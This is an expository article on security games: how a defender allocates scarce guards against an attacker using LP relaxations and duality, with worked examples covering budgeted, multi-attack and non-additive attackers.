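# Planning a defence against an attacker assumed stronger than the real one: relaxations and linear programmes in security games

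## Security games, linear programmes and why a stronger imagined attacker is safe to plan for

A security game is a mathematical model in which a defender has fewer guards, patrols or inspectors than there are places worth protecting. An attacker learns how the defender allocates these resources and then chooses where to strike. Researchers have worked on these games since about 2007, and some of the results have gone into daily use. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the model to the oversight of AI systems. It lists the US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport among the users, and puts the savings to the US government at more than $100 million.

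Solving a security game means finding the defender's best plan, which is often too hard to compute. The difficulty frequently comes from the real attacker's limits on money, time and access, which can make it intractable even to work out how much damage a given attacker could do. A common solution is to ignore some of these limits. The imagined attacker can then do everything the real one can and more, so a plan that holds up against him also holds up against the real one. Optimisers call removing or loosening a constraint a relaxation, and a well-chosen relaxation can turn an intractable problem into a linear programme, which computers routinely solve at large scale. The drawback is that the defender's plan is overcautious, because it assigns some guards to attacks that cannot happen.

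### One guard and two targets

Suppose the defender has one guard and two targets. She loses 6 if the attacker hits target 1 when it is unguarded, 3 if the attacker hits target 2 when it is unguarded, and nothing if the attacker hits the guarded target. If she always posts the guard at target 1, an attacker who knows this hits target 2 and she loses 3. If she always posts the guard at target 2, the attacker hits target 1 and she loses 6. Always posting the guard at the same target is a pure strategy, and the best pure strategy here loses 3.

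She can improve on that by choosing the guard's post at random. Let x₁ be the probability that the guard stands at target 1 and x₂ = 1 − x₁ the probability that he stands at target 2. These are called coverage probabilities, and the random plan is called a mixed strategy. An attack on target 1 now causes an average loss of 6(1 − x₁), one on target 2 causes an average loss of 3(1 − x₂), and the attacker picks the target with the larger loss. Raising x₁ makes target 1 less attractive and target 2 more attractive, until both average losses equal 2 at x₁ = 2/3. Beyond that point the defender is overprotecting target 1. Randomising reduces her average loss from 3 to 2 with the same single guard.

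The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the probabilities but not where the guard is today. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, justifies this by surveillance. An attacker who watches for a while learns how often each target has a guard, but he must plan the attack before the defender randomly chooses the day's posting. A game in which one player commits to a plan and the other sees it and responds is called a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described such contests in 1934.

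Committing to a strategy in advance can help a player, even though it gives the attacker information. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, give a small example (its numbers are payoffs, so here larger is better). The leader chooses U or D and the follower chooses L or R. If the follower plays L, the leader gets 2 from U and 1 from D. If he plays R, she gets 4 from U and 3 from D. U therefore always gives her one more than D. The follower prefers L against U and R against D. If both move at once, the leader plays U, the follower plays L, and she gets 2. If she can commit to D in advance, the follower switches to R and she gets 3. If she commits to a fair coin toss between U and D, the follower is indifferent between L and R, and she gets 3.5 if he breaks the tie in her favour.

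That convention about ties is part of the standard solution concept, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which is the defender's best commitment when the attacker observes it, responds in his own interest and breaks ties in her favour. The convention matters in general-sum games, where each player has separate payoffs and a target may be worth a great deal to the attacker and little to the defender. In a zero-sum game, the defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so her best commitment is also her best plan for simultaneous moves, and it makes no difference whether the attacker really carries out surveillance. Xu's example of a naturally zero-sum game is fare inspection on a metro, where the fine and the ticket price pass directly between the two sides. The two-target game above is also zero-sum.

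The number of pure strategies grows rapidly with the number of guards. Ten guards who can each stand at any of 100 targets can be posted in about 17 trillion different ways. But when the attacker strikes one target and the loss depends only on whether that target has a guard, the defender only needs to know the 100 coverage probabilities of her plan. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Mixed Strategies for Security Games with General Defending Requirements*, describe a case with three targets worth 3, one target worth 1, and two guards. Every pure strategy leaves some target worth 3 open and loses 3. Rotating the guards evenly through the three pairs of valuable targets covers each valuable target with probability 2/3, and the worst expected loss falls to 1.

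When an attacker picks one target, the defender can easily find the worst attack by working out the loss at each target and taking the largest. The problem is harder when an attack is a combination, such as a set of targets within a budget or a route through a network. The number of possible attacks then grows exponentially, and finding the worst one can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size.

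### Linear programmes and their duals

A linear programme (LP) asks for the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of variables, under constraints that are themselves weighted sums. In the notation of von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, with some letters changed, the standard form is

maximise c·y subject to My ≤ b and y ≥ 0,

where y is the list of unknowns, M a table of given numbers, and b and c lists of given numbers. Each such problem has a companion, its dual:

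minimise b·z subject to Mᵀz ≥ c and z ≥ 0.

A reading in terms of prices makes the pair less mysterious. Think of y as the amounts of various activities, c as what a unit of each activity yields, and b as the limited supplies that the activities use up. The dual puts a price z on each supply, high enough that the supplies consumed by any activity cost at least as much as the activity yields. At such prices the whole stock, worth b·z, must be worth at least as much as anything one could make from it. The proof takes one line:

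c·y ≤ z·My ≤ z·b.

This is weak duality. By strong duality, if both problems have feasible solutions, the lowest stock value in the dual equals the highest yield in the original. For an attacker, the activities are attacks, the yields are the losses he inflicts, and the supplies are resources such as his money and time.

In the two-target game, let y₁ and y₂ be the probabilities with which the attacker strikes each target. For a fixed defence he solves

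maximise 6(1 − x₁)y₁ + 3(1 − x₂)y₂ subject to y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 and y₁, y₂ ≥ 0.

He has one supply, a single attack, so the dual has one price t:

minimise t subject to t ≥ 6(1 − x₁), t ≥ 3(1 − x₂) and t ≥ 0.

The smallest number that is at least as large as both losses is the larger loss, which is what the attacker would obtain.

### The two inequalities

Write L(x, a) for the expected loss when the defender has committed to x and the attacker carries out attack a. Let A be the set of attacks really available, and let Â be a larger set that contains all of A. Define

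V(x) = the maximum of L(x, a) over a in A,

V̂(x) = the maximum of L(x, a) over a in Â.

V(x) is the worst that the real attacker can do against a defence x, and V̂(x) is the worst that the imagined, stronger attacker can do. Let x* minimise V and x̂ minimise V̂ over the same set of feasible defences. The defender would like x* but can only compute x̂.

Enlarging a set never lowers the maximum over it, so V(x) ≤ V̂(x) for every x. At x = x̂ this becomes the guarantee:

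V(x̂) ≤ V̂(x̂).

Solving the relaxed problem gives the defender the right-hand side, the certified loss. The real attacker cannot cause a greater loss.

To see how much the caution costs, extend the chain by one step:

V(x̂) ≤ V̂(x̂) ≤ V̂(x*).

The new step holds because x̂ minimises V̂, so no other defence, x* included, does better against the imagined attacker. Subtracting V(x*) from both ends gives

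V(x̂) − V(x*) ≤ V̂(x*) − V(x*).

The left side is the excess loss, the extra damage the defender suffers from the real attacker because she planned against a stronger one. The right side is the relaxation gap at x*, the amount by which the relaxation overstates the loss under the best defence against the real attacker. The proof needs only that Â contains A and that both attackers seek the defender's greatest loss, so it does not rely on guards, linearity or duality. The argument can fail if the attacker has other aims, because an attacker given an extra option may prefer it to a more harmful attack.

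Planning against a stronger attacker is safe, but it can cause the defender to lose much more than necessary. Suppose that in the two-target game the real attacker cannot reach target 2, and the defender ignores this. She covers target 1 with probability 2/3 and certifies a loss of 2, which the real attacker then causes at target 1. If she had used what she knew, she would have kept the guard at target 1 permanently and lost nothing. With the guard always there, the imagined attacker would cause a loss of 3 at the empty target 2 and the real attacker would cause none, so the relaxation gap is 3. The defender's excess loss of 2 is within that gap.

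A slightly sharper bound follows from the same chain. Write g(x) for the relaxation gap V̂(x) − V(x). Since V(x̂) equals V̂(x̂) − g(x̂), and V̂(x̂) is at most V̂(x*), the excess loss is at most g(x*) − g(x̂). A relaxation that exaggerates the danger by the same amount for every defence, however large, therefore doesn't make the defender's plan any worse. It only makes the certificate look worse than it should. The plan can be worse when the relaxation exaggerates the danger much more for good defences than for mediocre ones.

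Both bounds depend on x*, which the defender could not compute, so in practice one looks for a bound on the gap that holds for every x. If V̂(x) ≤ c·V(x) for all x, the chain gives V(x̂) ≤ c·V(x*), so the cautious plan loses at most c times as much as the best one. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Randomized Max-Vertex-Coverage Interdiction under Matroid Constraints*, prove a more general version for any stand-in for the attacker's best value, including one that sometimes understates it. If the stand-in is too low by a factor of at most c₁ and too high by a factor of at most c₂, and the defender solves her own problem to within a factor of c₃, her plan is within a factor of c₁c₂c₃ of the best. For a relaxation, c₁ is 1 because a relaxation never understates the attacker's best value.

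### A recipe in four steps

The inequalities imply that planning for an imagined attacker stronger than the real one is safe. Duality also makes it convenient, and the procedure has four steps.

1. Fix the defence x and write down the attacker's problem: maximise L(x, a) over a in A.
2. Relax it by enlarging A to a set Â that linear constraints describe, so that the attacker's problem becomes an LP.
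3. Replace that LP by its dual, which has the same optimal value but is a minimisation.
4. Merge the dual with the defender's own minimisation, and solve for x and the dual prices z together.

The dual is needed because the defender faces a minimum of a maximum. She minimises over x what the attacker maximises over y, and no LP solver accepts an objective that one set of variables pushes down while another pushes it up. The objective also multiplies the x's by the y's, so it is not linear in the two together. After step 3 both players' variables push the same way, and a minimum over x of a minimum over z is just one minimum over the pair. In the two-target game the merged programme is

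minimise t subject to t ≥ 6(1 − x₁), t ≥ 3(1 − x₂), x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁, x₂, t ≥ 0,

with the solution x₁ = 2/3, x₂ = 1/3 and t = 2. The merger stays linear here because the defence enters the attacker's LP only through c, the yields of his attacks, and the dual has c on the right-hand side of its constraints. A defence that also changed what an attack costs, or how much money the attacker has, would bring products of x and z back in.

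By weak duality, any defence x and dual variables z that satisfy the constraints guarantee that the loss is at most b·z. A defender who stops the solver early therefore still has a valid, though looser, bound.

One could avoid the dual by writing a separate constraint t ≥ L(x, a) for every attack a. For two targets, this gives the same programme. For an attacker with exponentially many combinations, the list of constraints is too long to write out. The usual remedy is constraint generation, in which one solves the programme with only a few attacks, looks for an attack that does more damage than t, adds its constraint, and repeats. Looking for that attack means solving the attacker's problem, so this step is NP-hard if his problem is.

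Wang and Wang call steps 3 and 4 "dualize-and-combine" and treat them as standard. Robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics for finding decisions that remain acceptable for all data within a stated range, relies heavily on the same steps, with uncertain data in place of the attacker. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) derives all three of its robust models by writing the worst case as an inner maximisation and then replacing it with its LP dual. When flat faces bound the range of the data, the result is again an LP, and *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) notes that its size grows only polynomially with the size of the original problem and the dimensions of the range. Curved ranges need more general forms of duality, which *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) sets out case by case, and the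 merged problem may not be an LP.

Having an LP in step 2 does not ensure that step 4 is easy, as Wang and Wang's own game shows. The attacker picks a limited set of nodes in a network and gains the value of every link that touches a node he has hit and the defender has left open. The natural LP relaxation lets him hit half of one node and half of another. Suppose there are 100 nodes with a link of value 1 between each pair, no defence, and an attacker who may hit 50 nodes. Hitting 50 whole nodes touches 3,725 links, while hitting half of every node touches all 4,950, because each link collects one half from either end. The ratio is 1.33, and Wang and Wang prove that it never exceeds 4/3 in any network under any defence. That is accurate for a relaxation of a hard problem, but the merged programme needs a variable for every subset of nodes. It also depends on how often the defender protects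 both ends of a link at the same time, for which they find no compact description. They therefore use a cruder approximation that counts a link twice when the attacker hits both its ends. It can overstate the attacker's gain by a factor of 2, but the defender can solve it in polynomial time.

### What one can relax

The requirement most often relaxed is that choices be whole. A thief cannot take four tenths of a painting, but letting him do so in the model removes the condition that makes many attackers' problems hard. Chen, Wu and Zhang (2022), in *Approximation Algorithms for Interdiction Problem with Packing Constraints*, study a leader who withholds items from a follower, who then packs the most valuable selection that fits. At one point they allow the follower to take fractions of the small items, describe him as a "stronger follower", and conclude that his relaxed profit is at least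 his true profit, or V ≤ V̂ in their setting.

Allowing y₁ and y₂ to be fractions did not change the answer in the two-target game, because an average of two losses cannot exceed the larger one. The same holds for any loss that is linear in the attack, if the enlarged set contains only averages of real attacks. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) states the equivalent result for robust optimisation: replacing a set of data with its convex hull, meaning the set together with all its averages, leaves the solutions unchanged. For such losses, the answer can change only when the linear constraints also admit points that are not averages of real attacks.

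The planner can also relax side constraints on the attacker. For example, a saboteur with two hours cannot visit every substation in a region. If that time limit complicates the calculation, the planner can drop it, or extend it to three hours where that is easier to work with. Limits on money, equipment or the number of accomplices can be relaxed in the same way.

A defender can also relax her beliefs about the attacker's aims by assuming that he wants whatever hurts her most. She then chooses the worst-case policy, which minimises her largest possible loss. An attacker with particular aims uses only some of the available attacks, and the limit on her loss holds for all of them.

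Knowledge is the subtlest of the four. Assuming that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities exactly is already a relaxation, since few real attackers do. Kim and colleagues defend it as a "conservative design principle" and expect a policy that withstands partial leakage to do well in milder conditions too. In zero-sum games, the loss to a less informed attacker cannot exceed V(x), because he still has to choose an attack in A and none of them causes a greater loss. But how much knowledge to assume is a matter of judgement. Suppose the planner in the two-target game assumes the attacker can see where the guard stands today. He always strikes the empty target, so the expected loss is 3x₁ + 6x₂. Randomising no longer helps, and the best defence keeps the guard permanently at target 1 for a loss of 3. If the real attacker sees only the probabilities, that defence still loses 3, whereas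 the best defence against him would lose 2.

### Relaxing the defender's side

Every relaxation so far has loosened a constraint on the attacker. Loosening the defender's constraints has the opposite effect. The minimum over a larger set of defences is lower or equal, so the relaxed value is optimistic, and the plan that attains it may be impossible to carry out.

Bai and colleagues give a three-target example in which protecting a target requires a minimum amount of resource. Targets a and b are worth 2 each and need 3 units each, target c is worth 1 and needs 1 unit, and the defender has 4 units. If partial protection counted proportionally, she could put 15/8 units on each of a and b and 1/4 on c, and the worst expected loss would be 3/4. In reality, 4 units can't protect both a and b on the same day, so their coverage probabilities add up to at most 1. One of them is therefore at most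 1/2, which means the worst expected loss is at least 1 whatever she does, and reporting 3/4 would understate it. She can achieve exactly 1 by protecting c every day and a or b with probability 1/2 each.

Whole-number postings can fail in the same way even when each guard is simply on or off duty. Korzhyk and colleagues consider four targets and two guards, each of whom covers one pair of targets at a time from a short list of permitted pairs. The LP assigns probability 1/2 to each permitted pair, which adds up to full coverage of all four targets, but no actual day's schedule covers more than three. They also show that finding the best real strategy in games of this type is NP-hard, even when the payoffs are zero-sum, so a better LP is unlikely to fix the problem in general.

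Coverage probabilities are implementable if some lottery over real postings produces them. When each guard protects one target at a time, the probabilities can be written in a table with a row for each guard, a column for each target, and a zero wherever a guard cannot serve. Each row must add up to at most 1, because a guard is in one place at a time, and each column must also add up to at most 1. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*, call these limits grid constraints. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem says that every table that meets them is a weighted average of tables that contain only zeros and ones and obey the same limits. Each zero-one table is a posting, and its weight is the probability of using it. For example, two guards who each spend a third of their time at each of three targets can use the postings (a, b), (b, c) and (c,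 a) with probability 1/3 each. The number of postings needed grows at most with the square of the number of guards and targets together, and Korzhyk and colleagues point to an algorithm that finds them in polynomial time. Blocki and colleagues remark that other work often solves for coverage probabilities alone, in the "hope" that a lottery exists.

Where the theorem does not apply, the defender can sometimes use extra resources to make up for what the relaxation overstated. In the model of Bai and colleagues, she can always find a real mixed strategy that does at least as well as the fractional plan would if her resources were reduced by the largest requirement of any single target. When she has plenty of resources, this reduction makes little difference. The guarantee fails once neighbouring targets share resources, and the gap between the fractional plan and the best real one can then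 be arbitrarily large. Li, Tran-Thanh and Wu (2020), in *Defending with Shared Resources on a Network*, treat a related problem in which attacks also spread to neighbours and the defender looks for one fixed allocation. Their rounded LP solution matches the best possible result but may need twice the resources.

The defender can more safely search a smaller set of defences than the true one, containing only plans she knows she can carry out. The guarantee V(x̂) ≤ V̂(x̂) still holds, because it applies to any defence she chooses, but the bound on excess loss then compares her only with the best plan in that smaller set. Bai and colleagues do this with an algorithm that starts from a short list of real postings and repeatedly adds one that protects the currently weakest targets. On several large real-world networks, a mixture of about five postings did far better than the best single fixed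 posting, and in many cases came close to the optimum.

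## An attacker with a budget for several targets

Suppose the attacker has enough money or people to strike several targets at once. The defender loses v_i if target i is hit while unguarded, and losses add up across targets. An attempt on target i uses c_i of the attacker's total budget B, whether or not a guard is there. The defender has m guards, each of whom can protect any one target, and x_i is again the probability that target i has a guard.

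For a fixed defence, the attacker has to choose the set of targets that maximises expected damage within his budget. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. With 30 targets, there are more than a billion sets to consider.

### Deriving the linear programme

Let a_i be 1 if the attacker strikes target i and 0 if he does not. His problem is

maximise Σ v_i(1 − x_i)a_i subject to Σ c_i a_i ≤ B and a_i = 0 or 1 for every i.

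The budget constraint is already linear, so only the yes-or-no choices a_i keep the attacker's problem from being an LP. Replacing each a_i with a fraction y_i between 0 and 1 makes it one. The imagined attacker can then, for example, carry out 40 per cent of an attack for 40 per cent of the cost and do 40 per cent of the damage.

The dual needs a price for each of his constraints. Let λ be the price of a unit of budget, and let μ_i be the price of the limit y_i ≤ 1, which stops him from hitting the same target more than once. The dual is then

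minimise Bλ + Σ μ_i subject to c_iλ + μ_i ≥ v_i(1 − x_i) for every i, with λ and μ_i non-negative.

The defence enters only through the yields v_i(1 − x_i), so the merged programme is linear as well:

minimise Bλ + Σ μ_i
subject to c_iλ + μ_i ≥ v_i(1 − x_i) for every i,
Σ x_i ≤ m, 0 ≤ x_i ≤ 1, λ ≥ 0 and μ_i ≥ 0.

With 30 targets it has 61 variables and 31 constraints, apart from the simple bounds.

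The fractional attacker's best plan shows what the prices λ and μ_i mean. He ranks the targets by expected damage per unit of cost, v_i(1 − x_i)/c_i, and attacks them in that order until his budget runs out, usually partway through a target. λ is the damage per unit of cost at that last target. If he has not attacked any target in full, every μ_i can be zero. λ is then the most damage that one unit of budget can do at any target, and the certified loss is Bλ. If he has attacked some targets in full, λ is the most damage that a further unit of budget would add, and μ_i is the damage he gets from target i beyond λc_i.

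The defender therefore tries to reduce the most damage the attacker can do per unit of budget. If two targets are equally valuable, the one that takes less of the budget to attack needs more protection.

### An example with three targets

Let the targets have values 10, 6 and 6 and attack costs 3, 2 and 2. The attacker has a budget of 4 and the defender has one guard.

The real attacker can afford target 1 alone, or targets 2 and 3 together. Target 1 together with either of the others would cost 5. The first attack causes an expected loss of 10(1 − x₁). The second causes 12 − 6(x₂ + x₃), which is 6 + 6x₁ when the guard is always on duty somewhere. The two are equal at x₁ = 1/4, where both are 7.5. The true optimum is therefore x* = (0.25, 0.375, 0.375), with a loss of 7.5. (Any other split of the remaining 0.75 between targets 2 and 3 does equally well.)

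In the LP, suppose that all the μ's are zero and every target offers the same damage per unit of cost. Then 10(1 − x₁) = 3λ and 6(1 − x₂) = 6(1 − x₃) = 2λ. Since the coverage probabilities add up to 1,

3 − 3λ/10 − λ/3 − λ/3 = 1,

which gives λ = 60/29, or about 2.07. The LP policy is x̂ = (11/29, 9/29, 9/29), roughly (0.38, 0.31, 0.31), and the certified loss is 4λ = 240/29, or 8.28.

The fractional attack y = (12/29, 20/29, 20/29) confirms that no defence does better in the LP. It costs exactly 4 and, with no guard, would do damage of 120/29 at each of the three targets. Wherever the defender sends her one guard, at least two targets still suffer this damage, for a total of at least 240/29.

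The table compares x*, x̂ and a third policy, x′ = (7/13, 3/13, 3/13), which is best if the attacker's budget is only 3.

| Attack | Cost | Loss under x* | Loss under x̂ | Loss under x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 3 | 7.50 | 6.21 | 4.62 |
| Targets 2 and 3 | 4 | 7.50 | 8.28 | 9.23 |
| Target 1 and half of target 2 (imagined only) | 4 | 9.375 | 8.28 | 6.92 |

A real attack, on targets 2 and 3, reaches the certified loss of 8.28, so the certificate for x̂ is as low as it could be. The policy is still not optimal, because the defender loses 8.28 − 7.5 = 0.78 more than she has to. The last row of the table shows why. An attacker who hits target 1 has one unit of budget left over. The real attacker cannot use it, but the imagined one spends it on half of another target. Against x*, this raises the damage from 7.5 to 9.375, so the LP's solution is not x* but a policy that moves some of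 the guard's time to target 1, which is unnecessary against the real attacker.

The inequalities that hold for any relaxation limit the excess loss to at most the relaxation gap at x*, which is 9.375 − 7.5 = 1.875. The actual excess is less than half of that.

Now let the attacker's real budget be 3. His budget no longer covers two targets, so he hits only target 1 under the LP policy and causes a loss of 6.21. The best policy against him is x′, under which the loss is 4.62. The excess loss has doubled to 1.59.

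In this example, the whole excess loss comes from allowing fractions, not from the defender's wrong estimate of the budget. Solving the LP again with B = 3 gives the same x̂, as does any other budget up to 5.8. Up to that point the fractional attacker attacks no target in full, so the defender's best reply is always to equalise damage per unit of cost. Only the certificate changes, in proportion to B.

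That insensitivity also helps when the defender misjudges the attacker's budget. If she computes the exact optimum for a budget of 4 and the attacker turns out to have 3, she loses 7.5, compared with 6.21 under the LP policy. If she computes the exact optimum for 3 and he turns out to have 4, she loses 9.23. The LP policy always ranks between the other two columns.

### How far the fractions can mislead

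The fractional attacker chooses targets in order of damage per unit of budget, so he attacks at most one of them only partially. The real attacker's budget would cover either all the fully attacked targets together or the partially attacked target on its own. The fractional attacker's damage is at most the sum of the damage from these two real attacks, so V̂(x) ≤ 2V(x) for every defence x. The LP policy therefore loses at most twice as much as the best policy.

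The same argument gives an additive bound, which is often more useful. The certificate overstates the real attacker's damage by less than the expected loss at a single target. That loss is a large share of the total when the attacker's budget covers only one or two targets, as in the example, but about a twentieth when it covers twenty targets of similar value and cost.

Both bounds assume that the attacker has the budget to attack any single target. The defender therefore has to remove every target with c_i > B before she solves the LP. Otherwise, if the attacker has a budget of 4, the LP would count 80 units of damage from a target worth 100 that costs 5 to attack, and she would waste guards on a target he cannot attack.

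She can also make the relaxation tighter. In the example with budget 4, no affordable attack includes both target 1 and target 2, or both target 1 and target 3. Fractional attacks should therefore satisfy y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₃ ≤ 1. With prices p and q for these two limits in place of λ and the μ's, the merged programme becomes

minimise p + q subject to p + q ≥ 10(1 − x₁), p ≥ 6(1 − x₂), q ≥ 6(1 − x₃),

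together with the limits on x. Its solution is x* with p = q = 3.75, so the certified loss is exactly 7.5. These two inequalities remove every fractional attack that is not an average of real ones. In larger problems the number of inequalities needed to do this can grow exponentially, and a planner would normally add only those that the current solution violates.

When costs are small whole numbers, the defender may not need the relaxation. Dynamic programming works through the targets one by one, recording the most damage possible for each amount of money from 0 to B. It finds the worst real attack in about n × B steps for n targets, which makes constraint generation practical. The LP is more attractive when the budget is a large number or when the attacker faces several limits, such as money, staff and time. Each extra limit adds only one variable to the merged programme, but it also weakens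 the guarantee. With r limits, the fractional attacker may partly attack up to r targets, so the factor of 2 becomes r + 1.

### Attacks of equal cost

If every attack costs the same and the budget pays for exactly k of them, the fractional attacker buys k whole targets and has no money left for part of another. The relaxation is then exact, so V̂(x) = V(x) for every defence x.

If the attacker's budget is not a multiple of the cost of an attack, the defender should first round it down to the nearest multiple. Consider three targets worth 6 each that cost 2 each to attack, an attacker with a budget of 3, and one guard. The LP lets the attacker hit one and a half targets and certifies a loss of 6, but he can hit only one and cause a loss of 4. Reducing the budget to 2 lowers the certified loss to 4. The policy was already right, because the solution with either budget is to cover each target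 with probability 1/3.

Emadi and Bhattacharya (2020), in *On the Characterization of Saddle Point Equilibrium for Security Games*, study the zero-sum version with k attacks and additive losses. Their key lemma is that any list of attack probabilities between 0 and 1 that adds up to k comes from some lottery over sets of exactly k targets. They prove it by induction on the number of targets, but one can also construct the lottery directly by laying the probabilities end to end along a line of length k, picking a random starting point in the first unit, and marking that point and every point a whole number of units further on. The attacker hits the targets whose segments contain the k marks. No segment is longer than 1, so he never picks the same target twice. With two attacks and probabilities 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, he hits targets 1 and 2 with probability 0.4, 1 and 3 with probability 0.2, and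 2 and 3 with probability 0.4. The same construction turns a defender's coverage probabilities into daily postings for m interchangeable guards.

The lemma lets Emadi and Bhattacharya write an LP with one variable per target. Without it, they would need a variable for every possible combination of attacks, and there are about 75 million ways to choose five targets out of 100.

The attacker's best response is simply to hit the k targets with the largest expected losses. The defender therefore has to minimise the sum of the k largest of the numbers v_i(1 − x_i). In the merged LP this sum takes the form

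kλ + Σ max(0, v_i(1 − x_i) − λ),

at the best choice of λ. The same formula applies to an attacker who deletes up to k features from a classifier's input.

Defending against two attacks can require a noticeably different plan from defending against one. Suppose that three targets have values 10, 6 and 1, all attacks cost the same, and the defender has one guard. Against a single attack, she equalises the losses at the two valuable targets with x = (0.625, 0.375, 0) and loses 3.75. If the attacker can strike twice, this policy loses 7.5. The best policy is then x = (0.9, 0.1, 0), with expected losses of 1, 5.4 and 1 at the three targets if attacked, and a total loss of 6.4. The attacker will hit target 2 anyway, and the same amount of guarding saves more at target 1, so the defender adds protection there until target 1 is no more attractive than target 3. In the LP, λ = 1, which is the loss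 a third attack would add, and μ₂ = 4.4.

Emadi and Bhattacharya find that this pattern holds in general. The defender protects a group of the most valuable targets so that each has the same expected loss, and leaves the rest open, except that one further target may have partial protection. The attacker hits the targets in the top group with probabilities inversely proportional to their values. He may also hit with certainty some less valuable targets, which the defender leaves unprotected. Once the targets are sorted by value, the groups can begin and end in only a limited number of places, and a formula gives the loss for each. An earlier method of theirs took time proportional to the square of the number of targets. The new method skips infeasible combinations and takes time proportional to the number of targets. Any method has to read every value, so none can improve on this by more than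 a constant factor.

### An attacker with his own preferences

All of this depends on the attacker wanting to cause the losses the defender wants to avoid. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr drop that assumption in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (2011). In their model, each side has its own payoffs, which add up across targets, and the attacker strikes several targets at once. Korzhyk's doctoral thesis, *Security Games* (2013), gives the attacks of 11 September 2001 and those in Mumbai in 2008 as the motivation.

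With a single attack, a defender in the standard model can find her best commitment by minimising the attacker's gain, even when the two sides value the targets differently. Korzhyk shows that this no longer works when the attacker can strike more than once, using an example with two targets, two attacks and one guard. Suppose that if target 1 is hit unguarded, the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 3, and that if target 2 is hit unguarded, she loses 2 and he gains 8. He attacks both targets whatever she does. Minimising his gain would put the guard at target 2, which saves her 2, but she should guard target 1, which saves her 10.

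Korzhyk and his co-authors give a fast algorithm for the Nash equilibrium of this game, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own. The algorithm starts with a defender who has no guards, so the attacker takes his favourite targets. It then increases the number of guards continuously, allowing fractions of a guard, and adjusts both strategies to keep them in equilibrium. In some phases the extra coverage goes to targets already under attack, while in others the attacker has to shift some probability to a new target before the defender can add more. There are at most six phases per target, and each takes time proportional to the number of targets.

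Korzhyk works through an example with four targets, three guards and two attacks. The final coverage is about (0.81, 1, 0.68, 0.52) and the attack probabilities are (0.3, 1, 0.1, 0.6). The attacker always hits target 2, even though it is always guarded, because he still gains 1 there, whereas his expected gain from each of the other three is 0.97.

Korzhyk and colleagues also prove that any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, so the defender doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the attacker is playing. In *Additive Security Games*, Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022) later sorted the equilibria into seven types with explicit formulas. Their method is slower, taking time proportional to the cube of the number of targets, or to the square when a guard protects a target completely, but it makes the equilibria's structure easier to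 see.

When an attacker can observe the defender's strategy and attack several targets, the defender's best commitment can differ from every Nash equilibrium strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that computing this commitment is NP-hard. The standard method solves one LP for each response the attacker might choose and keeps the best result. This works well for a single attack, but k attacks require an LP for every set of k targets. The number of LPs is manageable when k is fixed at two or three, but not when k grows with the number of targets.

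With the defender's own losses as the v_i, the budgeted LP gives her a worst-case policy. But she loses the chance to exploit the attacker's preferences, for example by leaving unprotected a target that he likes and she hardly values.

### When losses do not add up

A second assumption has been that the damage from hitting two targets equals the sum of the damage from hitting each alone. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, show that this can be badly wrong in a network. They measure the value of a network by squaring the number of nodes in each connected part and adding the squares, so a connected network of 20 nodes is worth 400. In their example, removing node 1 leaves 19 connected nodes and lowers the value by 400 − 361 = 39, and removing only node 2 also lowers it by 39. But the two nodes together form a bridge, so removing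 both splits the network in two and lowers the value by 238, more than three times the sum of the separate losses, 78. Nodes 3 and 4 show a slight effect in the other direction, with losses of 75 each but only 142 together.

The defender in this example can guard one of these pairs at a time. If she adds up the individual values, she guards nodes 1 and 2 with probability 0.34 and nodes 3 and 4 with probability 0.66. With the true values, the probabilities are 0.63 and 0.37. The LP bounds her expected loss under the additive plan at 51, but an attack on nodes 1 and 2 causes an average loss of 157. With the best plan, she loses 89. The LP is solved correctly, but its bound fails because the model's value for one of the attacks is too low.

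Adding up losses is safe when damage overlaps, as it does for nodes 3 and 4, because the sum is then too high. The sum can be too low when targets back each other up, since the serious damage comes only after both fail. A cautious planner can repair the model by raising the individual values until no attack does more damage than the sum of its targets' values. If nodes 1 and 2 count as 119 each and nodes 3 and 4 as 75 each, the defender guards the first pair with probability 0.61 and certifies a loss of 92, only 3 more than under the best plan. Clanin and Bhattacharya prove that every non-additive game has a unique nearest additive game. That game may be a good approximation, but it may also understate some losses, and a certificate requires that none be understated.

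An exact solution requires more information than coverage probabilities. Suppose that nodes 1 and 2 are each guarded half the time. If both guards are always on duty at the same time, an attack on both nodes causes a loss of 238 half the time, or 119 on average. If the guards alternate, exactly one node is unguarded at any time and the loss is 39. The coverage probabilities are the same in both cases, but the average loss is about three times as high in the first.

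Wang and Shroff deal with this by splitting the damage from each set into contributions from its members and from their combinations. For nodes 1 and 2 the split is 39 + 39 + 160, and the 160 counts only when both are open. If the attacker can hit at most c targets, with c fixed, the number of contributions grows only polynomially with the number of targets. They then prove that the game is solvable in polynomial time if and only if a simpler problem is. In the simpler problem, the defender receives a given reward or penalty for every combination of targets she covers completely, and has to pick the best single posting.

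With additive losses and interchangeable guards, this simpler problem means picking the m targets with the largest weights. When losses also depend on pairs of targets, it includes quadratic optimisation with yes-or-no variables, which is NP-hard, so the game is NP-hard in general. Some special cases remain tractable. One is a tree network in which the defender pays for each node she protects instead of having a fixed number of guards. Another is a network so sparse that it consists of very small disconnected pieces, which a computer can search exhaustively.

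### Drones with a payload and a battery

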